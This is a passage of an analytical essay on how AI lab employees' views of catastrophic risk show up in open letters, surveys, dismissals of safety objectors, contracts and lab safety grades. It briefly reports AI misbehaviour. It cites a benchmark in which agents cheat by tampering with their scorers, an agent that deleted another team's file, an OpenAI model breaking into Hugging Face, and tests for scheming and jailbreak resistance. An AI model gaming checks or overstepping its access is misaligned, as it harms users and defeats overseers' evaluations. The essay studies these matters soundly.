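Signatures at Anthropic rose from six on the October statement to 533 on the July letter. Some staff surely became more worried, but the two counts can't show how many, because the requests and the circumstances also differed. The October statement called for governments to ban superintelligence, which several signers' employers were trying to build. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all actively pursuing it. The July letter called for preparation and had the support of two of the companies. AI had also improved a great deal in between, and an OpenAI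 model had just broken into Hugging Face.

The leaders' signatures are easier to compare because the *AI Safety Index* also lists who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed that statement, but none of them signed the call for a ban.

The institute's counts of zero are even weaker evidence than the ones in July. Six signatures would be about one for every thousand people at Anthropic in July 2026, though the company was smaller when the statement came out. At that rate, a lab of 1,200 people would have about one signature on average, and roughly a one in four chance of none. The zero for Meta may also be wrong, because the institute's newsletter mentions AI researchers from Meta among the signatories. Perhaps they had left Meta by the time someone checked.

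Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the most demanding of these texts, and no chief executive of the American labs on the institute's list did. This suggests that concern about superintelligence is not limited to American labs, but one person's signature is little evidence of what Zhipu's researchers think.

### Protest about military AI

Lab staff also organise over issues that have little to do with catastrophe. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse as well.

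Lee reports 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI on the first Friday. Organisers verified the signers, who could be current or former employees and could stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google. About half gave their names. Fortune (2026) reports that the total was nearly 900 by 10 March, and that employees of rival companies backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

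Google's signers outnumbered OpenAI's by about seven to one in February, but in July OpenAI had 330 and Google 191. The letters' different subjects and the companies' different workforces seem to explain this change better than concern about catastrophe does. Google is far larger and has a tradition of protest over military work. In 2018, thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

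A person can also have one of these worries without the other. An engineer might hate the idea of autonomous weapons and think talk of extinction distracts from them. A colleague might fear extinction so much that they want the American military to have the best AI, in case a less careful country develops it first. Others see armed, unsupervised machines as a step towards losing control, and would sign both letters. Comparing the letters' named signers would give a rough idea of how large this last group is.

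The February letter also shows that a lack of signatures from a company doesn't necessarily mean its staff disagreed. The letter was open only to current and former staff of Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic's employees could not sign it, even though Anthropic was the company refusing the Pentagon's demands.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe | Refuse to allow mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
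| Addressed to | No single government or company | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Anthropic | 6 | Not invited | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | More than 50 | 330 |
| Google | 5, at Google DeepMind | Almost 400 | 191 |
| Meta | 0, but disputed | Not invited | 62 |
| xAI | 0 | Not invited | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | Not invited | 0 |
| Zhipu | Chief executive | Not invited | 0 |

The February column uses Engadget's early count, because the later totals don't separate the companies.

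Organisers of such letters usually want to change opinion as well as record it. The February letter argued that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed in July because the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. In the example of the ten engineers, a letter with three signatures could be enough to show the other five that they weren't alone. A lab's staff may therefore speak more freely after a letter, even if nobody has changed their mind.

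### Surveys of lab staff

A confidential survey could measure private agreement much better than any letter, but no published one seems to give results for named frontier labs. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that survey covers researchers in general. The interviews on intelligence explosions by Field and colleagues included only seven current lab researchers, too few to compare companies.

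The closest attempt comes from AIWI, a nonprofit that works to improve protection for AI employees. It and Coventry University have invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions online about concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their company handles such concerns. AIWI has promised a report on the results, which could be valuable, particularly on xAI. They are unlikely to settle how much staff agree about catastrophe, because the topics AIWI lists don't include how likely a disaster is. AIWI also says it won't compare companies, and respondents need not name their employer.

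AIWI has to balance anonymity against the risk of impostors. On its web page, it promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It also plans to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer. These checks are sensible, but the contradiction might deter frightened employees, who are among the people AIWI most needs to hear from.

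The *AI Safety Index* includes a company survey with 34 questions about whistleblowing policies, testing and safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered it officially. Their answers describe company policies rather than the views of staff, who could privately disagree about risk even at a company with excellent policies.

### What a good survey would ask

The Harvard event survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, has questions that could be reused. It asked people to choose the probability of an existential catastrophe from seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". It also asked how much they agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, and how much they had already heard about the arguments.

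A survey of lab staff would need different bands. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent, so a large share of answers could fall into the lowest band, which doesn't distinguish 4 percent from one in a million. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. An employee who expects governments to step in might say 30 percent under that assumption and 5 percent without it. A survey should ask for both estimates, or two people who agree about the technology could seem to disagree because they expect different things from governments.

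The question about what to do could offer options ranging from faster development to an immediate halt, with the tools in the July letter in between. Researchers should record each person's team, seniority and year of joining only in broad groups, because at a lab as small as DeepSeek, "pretraining", "senior" and "joined in 2023" together might identify one person.

Researchers could measure the gap between private and public agreement by randomly dividing a lab's staff into two groups, then asking one group for anonymous answers and the other for answers that could be published under their names. If 60 percent of the first group wanted a slowdown and only 20 percent of the second said so, or if most of the second group refused to reply, the signatures on a letter would be a poor guide to opinion at that lab.

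Statisticians use a method called randomised response for questions that are sensitive even in an anonymous survey, such as whether someone has kept quiet about a safety problem. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means, but researchers can still estimate the overall rate. If 65 percent say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who told the truth, so about 30 percent of staff have kept quiet. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answered honestly. With 200 replies, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, compared with 6 for the direct question.

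A survey could also test whether staff know each other's views by asking what share of their colleagues they think put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. Suppose the average guess at a lab is 20 percent and the true figure is 60 percent. Most of the staff would then share a worry that they think is unusual, and a manager could go years without hearing an objection.

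## Agreement or silence: what happens to staff who object

A manager may also hear no objections because the people who used to make them have gone. Staff who dislike how a lab handles risk can leave, or the lab can dismiss them. Those who stay can argue, keep quiet or change their minds. When objectors leave, the remaining staff agree more even though nobody has changed their mind, whereas objectors who stay and keep quiet only make it look as if staff agree.

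Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers think it releases models too quickly. Ten of them leave, the lab dismisses two, two complain openly and 26 say nothing. An outsider would hear objections from two of the remaining 88 researchers, or about 2 percent, although 28 of them, nearly a third, disagree with the lab. The numbers are hypothetical, but a gap this large could easily arise.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people complain less when they can easily leave, and that loyalty can make them complain more, because they stay and try to fix things. AI researchers can leave more easily than most people, since rivals compete to hire them. The staff with the most bargaining power may therefore quit over something that a less sought-after colleague would have stayed to argue about.

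Researchers could tell these explanations apart if they had the right evidence:

| Why a lab looks united | Anonymous survey of current staff | Private interviews with former staff | Effect of a safe way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree | Few object | Few objected | Little change |
| Objectors left | Few object | Many objected and quit over it | Little change |
| The lab dismissed objectors | Few object | Many objected, and they dispute why they lost their jobs | Little change at first |
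| Objectors keep quiet | Many object | Some objected but never said so | More objections |

Dismissals are the hardest to interpret, because labs dismiss people for many reasons. If a lab dismisses 5 percent of its staff every year regardless of their opinions, and three people object to its safety practices, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one of the three will lose their job that year. A fair test would compare objectors with colleagues who did similar work equally well and didn't object.

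### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

The most detailed public account of an objector at any of these labs is a lawsuit, so most of it is allegation. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that he lived in the office for his first four months. According to the filing, before accepting the job in 2024 he asked to speak to a co-founder and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, about how the company handled risk. He had assumed from Elon Musk's public warnings that xAI would take the danger seriously. If this is right, xAI's preference for hard workers did not keep out someone who cared a great deal about safety, and Musk's reputation helped to attract him.

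From December 2024 Kim reported to Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of research. Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless", said "AI will kill us all anyway", and wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Kim says he warned several times in 2025 that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and more training to refuse dangerous questions. He moved to the safety team full-time that month, and worked with Hendrycks on whether Grok discriminated against some racial groups.

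If Ba said this and meant it, he and Kim agreed that AI was extremely dangerous but disagreed about whether anyone could do anything about it. In a survey that covered only the probability of a catastrophe, Ba could have ranked among the most worried people at xAI.

Kim says that he gave Musk a progress report on Friday 12 September 2025, and that Musk complained that Ba couldn't name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to the company's leaders the following week. Kim alleges that on the Monday evening Ba told him the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. According to Kim, Ba later gave Hendrycks several different reasons for the decision. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no reply.

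Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. He says Musk had to intervene in August 2025, when Ba tried to avoid tests that European law required for a coding model. Kim comes closer to blaming Musk's own instructions in his account of July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He attributes this to clumsy instructions meant to correct a possible bias, and mentions in the same passage that Musk wanted the models to reject anything Musk considered "woke".

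This account is more favorable to Musk than the one from The Verge's anonymous sources. Both may be accurate, because Musk could want tests for weapons but not filters on offensive speech. The distinction also helps Kim's case, because if his complaints exposed Ba's failure to follow Musk's orders, Ba had a personal motive to get rid of him.

The timing of Kim's dismissal looks suspicious, but there are other possible explanations. Kim had been presenting his findings to various people since August, so a dismissal in almost any week since then would have fallen close to a presentation. He also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting, which would be a financial motive in addition to any retaliatory one. Business Insider reported at the time that xAI laid off about 500 of Grok's data labellers on the Friday that Kim met Musk. Kim had built the platform they used, so a reorganisation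 could have made him seem less necessary, though by his account he had already moved to safety work.

Hendrycks could confirm or contradict much of the story, but he isn't neutral. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Bloomberg also covered the lawsuit, but both articles rely on Kim's complaint for what happened inside xAI, so neither corroborates it.

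The nearest thing to a reply came at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026, which SpaceX attended after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena (CBS News, *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, 2026). Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages the company's government affairs, testified under oath that she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or his allegations (BKReader, *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she thought Castillo Madrid was lying (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). The testimony neither denied nor explained the dismissal, and by early December no formal answer from the companies or ruling on the claims seemed to be public.

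Kim told the council that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. In his lawsuit, he alleges that most of the safety team left after his dismissal. If the team was about that small, as few as two people may have left. That would hardly affect xAI's overall turnover, but it could leave the company with almost no one whose job was to object.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

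OpenAI has at least given its side of a similar dispute. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

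The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. People who tell outside evaluators about a model's dangers routinely handle sensitive information, and could break a rule while trying to do their job well. To judge the case, we would need to know what they shared, how clear the rule was, and whether OpenAI would dismiss someone who had been equally careless with a customer or an investor. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only asked outside researchers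 to comment on a safety document that contained nothing sensitive.

If staff believe that three colleagues lost their jobs because of contact with METR, they will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, even if OpenAI's investigation was entirely fair.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic by choice in early September 2026, after three years of researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly.

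Two colleagues who stayed replied to Coxon in public and agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods to "nudge" them towards better behaviour, as Nolan reported. Hubinger and Coxon differ on whether a company in this position can be behaving responsibly, and perhaps on whether a worried researcher does more good inside it or outside.

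These replies are good evidence that some people at Anthropic can say alarming things and keep their jobs. But Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, which gives them more job security than a new engineer has. They also weren't contradicting Dario Amodei, who thinks the danger is serious too.

Most of the sharpest public criticism comes from people who have already left. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the New York council had scheduled Coxon for its first hearing, on 5 October, alongside Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The companies planned to send their own representatives, three of whom worked on policy. Menin also invited current employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. Until many of them do, outsiders will hear mainly from people worried enough to quit and people whose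 job is to speak for their employer, and neither group is typical of staff.

### A sceptic leaves Meta

Attrition can also remove people who think the danger is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, rejects the arguments for extinction risk, and his quarrel with Meta was about how to build AI. He thinks language models have fundamental limits, and he founded AMI Labs to work on "world models", which are meant to understand how their surroundings behave. He suggested in a January 2026 Financial Times interview that some people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

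His departure probably raised the average level of concern among Meta's senior scientists, although he did not leave over AI risk. Shengjia Zhao, who warned of unprecedented risks the following July, became the most prominent scientist in Meta's AI division. Someone comparing Meta's leading researchers in 2024 and 2026 might think that individuals had become more worried, when the change came from one sceptic leaving and one worried scientist arriving.

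In June 2026 LeCun called xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). He thought Musk would struggle to hire top people because of how he had treated the previous team. LeCun competes for the same researchers, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, a lab that treats objectors badly will also put off applicants who expect to object, and so will hire fewer of them.

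### What contracts and laws allow staff to say

Some former staff have kept quiet because they signed agreements to do so. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had agreed. Those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The silence of people who left either company before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

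Confidentiality terms remain, so a former researcher can call a lab reckless but can't safely publish the internal test results that might prove it. Outsiders then have to decide whether to trust the researcher. The terms can also cover fairly trivial remarks. Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI in February 2025, saying the company had told him to delete a post on X or lose his job. In the post, he ranked Grok 3's expected coding ability below that of some OpenAI models.

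Non-compete clauses make it harder for staff to quit, though they don't restrict what staff can say. Nearly all such clauses are unenforceable in California, so a researcher who leaves OpenAI in protest can start at Anthropic the next week. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses in Britain that bar some staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, if the employer pays them monthly compensation.

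Legal protection for objectors mostly covers reports of lawbreaking. Kim is relying on a California law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. His lawyers therefore link his warnings to rules on weapons information, discrimination and consumer protection. An engineer who thinks a lab is acting legally but might kill everyone would get little help from that law. A bill that Menin introduced in October has the same limit, since it would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties paid by AI companies that break the law.

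Since January 2026, a newer California law, SB 53, has also protected some employees who warn about a catastrophic danger, even if the lab has broken no rule. It covers people whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, and protects what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on the warning. Most engineers don't have such jobs, and the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those covered employees can tell. Kim couldn't have used the law because he lost his job about two weeks before the governor signed it.

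### Objecting at a Chinese lab

No resignation like Coxon's or lawsuit like Kim's seems to have come to light at DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. Reports about people who leave these labs discuss pay, reorganisations and new companies. Some who left may have had safety worries that no reporter asked about.

In one of the best-known cases of public dissent in Chinese AI, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long essay on GitHub in July 2025, alleging that a team there had passed off other companies' models as its own. Huawei had already denied copying a rival's model, and nobody has confirmed who the writer was. Six years earlier, Chinese developers had used the same site to protest against 996, the practice of working from 9am to 9pm six days a week. Staff at Chinese companies do therefore object in public, at least when they can hide their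 names and the subject is fraud or working hours.

Liang Wenfeng says he looks for what people at DeepSeek already agree on before he pushes a project, so a researcher with doubts could decline to join in. To outsiders, this would look the same as having no doubts.

Some Chinese researchers also have fewer ways to leave. If the reports about travel permission are right, a senior researcher who fell out with a lab over safety might be unable to take a job abroad, and a non-compete could rule out the obvious alternatives at home. Hirschman's argument suggests that people who can't easily leave will complain more, but that is only likely if complaining is reasonably safe, and these researchers may decide to say nothing. The labs have published very little about their confidentiality terms or their rules on talking to foreign evaluators, so outsiders can't compare those terms and rules with OpenAI's.

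### Whether mission screening protects objectors

Mission screening could protect dissent by giving objectors a shared goal to appeal to. If a company tells applicants that disputes are ultimately settled by reference to the mission, an engineer who wants to delay a model can argue that the delay serves the mission. Colleagues who passed the same interview should at least understand the argument. Hubinger's and Marks's posts are consistent with this.

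Seniority explains the public cases at least as well. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. OpenAI screens only mildly for belief in its mission. Zhao signed the July letter while at Meta, which had no apparent reason to ask its star recruits about risk. So prominent researchers have spoken up at labs with strict, mild and apparently no screening for belief. The people xAI and OpenAI dismissed worked on safety but had less power. A better test would be how Anthropic treated a junior employee who publicly accused its leaders of breaking a safety promise, but no well-known case exists.

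The stock question might make resignations more likely, because candidates who could sincerely accept worthless shares are also the people most able to resign on principle. Coxon's resignation could be a sign that the question works as a test of character, but Anthropic loses someone who would have argued from inside with every resignation like his.

The claim that mission screening narrows dissent has better support. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks disagree about what to do, but all three think AI might kill everyone. Meta employed LeCun and Zhao at the same time for several months in 2025, and they disagree about whether the danger is real. LeCun seems unlikely to apply to Anthropic or to like its culture interview.

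The range of opinion at Anthropic is a little wider than these three suggest. Jeremy Hadfield, who works there, wrote in July that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. There may also be more sceptics than outsiders can see. If Anthropic's screen worked like the invented one with a correlation of 0.6, about a tenth of the people it hired would be unconcerned, which would be more than 500 people at its current size. Few staff have said publicly that they are unconcerned, perhaps because the real screen is stricter, or perhaps because it is awkward to call the risk overblown at a company whose chief executive talks about a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

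## Whether staff beliefs explain differences in safety practice

A lab can test its models badly even if it is full of worried researchers, and the law or customers can make a lab full of sceptics test well. The claim that hiring affects safety assumes that hiring selects people with certain views of AI risk, that these views shape the lab's decisions, and that the decisions show in its safety practice. Private surveys could test the first assumption. The other two depend on who has power inside a lab and how much outsiders can see.

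Even if every link holds, strict mission screening could have only a small effect on safety grades. Suppose, using invented and fairly generous numbers, that across many labs strict screening correlates at 0.6 with average concern about AI risk, concern correlates at 0.5 with cautious decisions, and cautious decisions correlate at 0.6 with good safety grades. If screening affects grades only through this chain, its correlation with them is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.18, and it accounts for about 3 percent of their variance.

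Worry about AI risk could also make a lab less cautious. Jacob Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who were racing because they were worried.

To affect safety practice, staff also need a way to influence decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found few ways for them to do so. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone except the executives can halt a release. Meta's rules give its board no power over releases, and xAI's don't specify who decides. Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer" and promises outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures. At most of these labs, the beliefs of a few leaders probably matter far more than the average belief among staff.

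### Frameworks, tests and grades

A safety framework is a lab's published rules for testing models for severe dangers and acting on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among them, but no Chinese lab was. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered those and loss of control, so its written rules were broader than Meta's, even though former staff called safety at xAI "dead".

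Labs test for dangerous capabilities by checking, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two of the institute's reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme or can do AI research alone. Meta had begun to test more but did not test for manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, which included no data on automated AI research. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had published little or nothing to assess.

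The leaders also have gaps in their testing. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran no chemical-risk tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By summer 2026 no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also said outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

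| Lab | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Published a framework? | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No | No |
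| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No | No |

The top and bottom of the table fit quite well with the idea that hiring explains differences in safety practice. Anthropic screens hardest for belief in a safety mission and comes first, while xAI selects for intensity and fails. But OpenAI, which screens only mildly, is much closer to Anthropic than to Meta.

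### What the grades measure

Seven experts assigned the grades, using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. The 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba surely means nothing, and OpenAI is so close to a grade boundary that the report lists it as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

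The grades are also an imperfect test of whether beliefs affect safety practice, because some of the indicators measure beliefs. One covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another covers whether the company has endorsed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. A lab whose leaders talk about extinction therefore gets a slightly better grade, even if it does no safety testing. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks depend less on beliefs, so they make a fairer test.

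The method also favours companies that publish a lot, especially in English, because the evidence is mostly public documents. The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, but the company didn't publish the results. The reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment. A Chinese company that reports to its regulator privately and in Chinese gets less credit than an American one that puts the same information on its website.

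The institute tries to correct for this by giving the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation and by including Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher who warned the UN about extinction, among them. It is hard to know how well this works.

Tests of the models depend less on what companies disclose. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists scores for how well models comply with government rules and company policies. Alibaba's model scored 0.79 out of 1, ahead of Google's at 0.74 and Meta's at 0.71, although Alibaba's overall grade is well below theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic still had the highest scores, at 0.93 and 0.90, and xAI had the lowest, at 0.40, so disclosure can't explain the whole ranking.

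A company's safety grade can also rise while its commitments get weaker. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. Anthropic then withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, which one reviewer said had undermined frameworks at every company. Its framework grade still rose to B-, apparently because the reviewers valued the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews.

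### Large differences within one company

The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

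| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between Google's best and worst models is nearly 55 percentage points, larger than the 50 points between Grok and the best model of all. The figures for Grok and Claude Fable alone are therefore weak evidence that xAI's staff care less about safety. Gray Swan dates Google's Neon and Hydrogen models six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Google can't have replaced its researchers or changed their minds within a week, so the models' size, training or purpose must explain most of that difference.

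The figures for single models are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, the same rate as Fable, but the plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The comparison includes only one Grok model, so we can't tell whether its rate of 50.9 percent is typical of xAI.

Rankings also depend on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a different result from FAR.AI, a safety research group that measured what it would cost an attacker to break models' safeguards against weapons and cyberattack requests. One of Google's older Gemini models was in the weak group with Grok, while Claude and GPT models were far harder to break.

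OpenAI and Anthropic do well on most of these measures but screen for belief in very different ways, so culture interviews probably don't explain why both do well.

### Six rival explanations

With only eight graded labs, statistics can't separate the effect of hiring from the effects of everything else that differs between them. Hiring and six rival explanations make seven factors, and a regression with seven factors and a constant would normally fit eight grades perfectly, even if the grades were random. Comparing pairs of labs is cruder but more informative.

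Meta and OpenAI are the best pair to compare because most of the star researchers in Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 memo came from OpenAI. If researchers' beliefs determined safety practice, Meta's practice should have moved towards OpenAI's. A year later Meta had improved, but its overall score was still almost a full grade point below OpenAI's, and the two companies' leaders spoke very differently about AI. This is some evidence that leaders' views matter more than researchers' views, though the star researchers were a small part of a large division and a testing programme takes time to build.

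However, a leader's fear of AI is not enough to produce good safety practice. Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, yet xAI has a failing safety grade. Zhipu's chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, but his company has no published framework and an F for existential safety. How a founder wants to address the danger may matter more than how serious he thinks it is, and Musk wants to address it by building advanced AI before his competitors do.

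**Legal duties.** Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report, within 24 hours, any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose the largest risks. These companies can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice that covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

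China regulates AI more heavily in some ways, but its rules mainly address other dangers. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly concerning content, discrimination and individual rights. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding. No national rule requires labs to publish what they would do if a model became dangerously capable.

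In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that could stop a release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of frontier models for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Most of the Chinese labs that build the leading models have not published their own frameworks or tests.

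DeepSeek and Alibaba recruit very differently but work under the same rules, and neither has published a safety framework. This fits an explanation based on law better than one based on hiring.

The timing suggests the law isn't the full explanation, though. American companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Many published theirs after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhipu and Mistral made the same promise there and haven't kept it. SB 53 may now stop American labs from dropping their frameworks, but it doesn't ensure the frameworks are good. Anthropic and xAI are both subject to it, and their frameworks are graded B- and D.

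Governments can also overrule everyone at a lab. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. These were among the most cautious release decisions of the year, and they would probably have happened whatever the staff believed.

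**Commercial position.** A lab that is behind may feel it can't accept delays. Meta and xAI were both trying to catch up in 2025 and hired very differently. Meta's safety grade then rose and xAI's fell, so being behind doesn't by itself force a lab to neglect safety. However, Meta could more easily afford to be cautious because advertising pays for its research.

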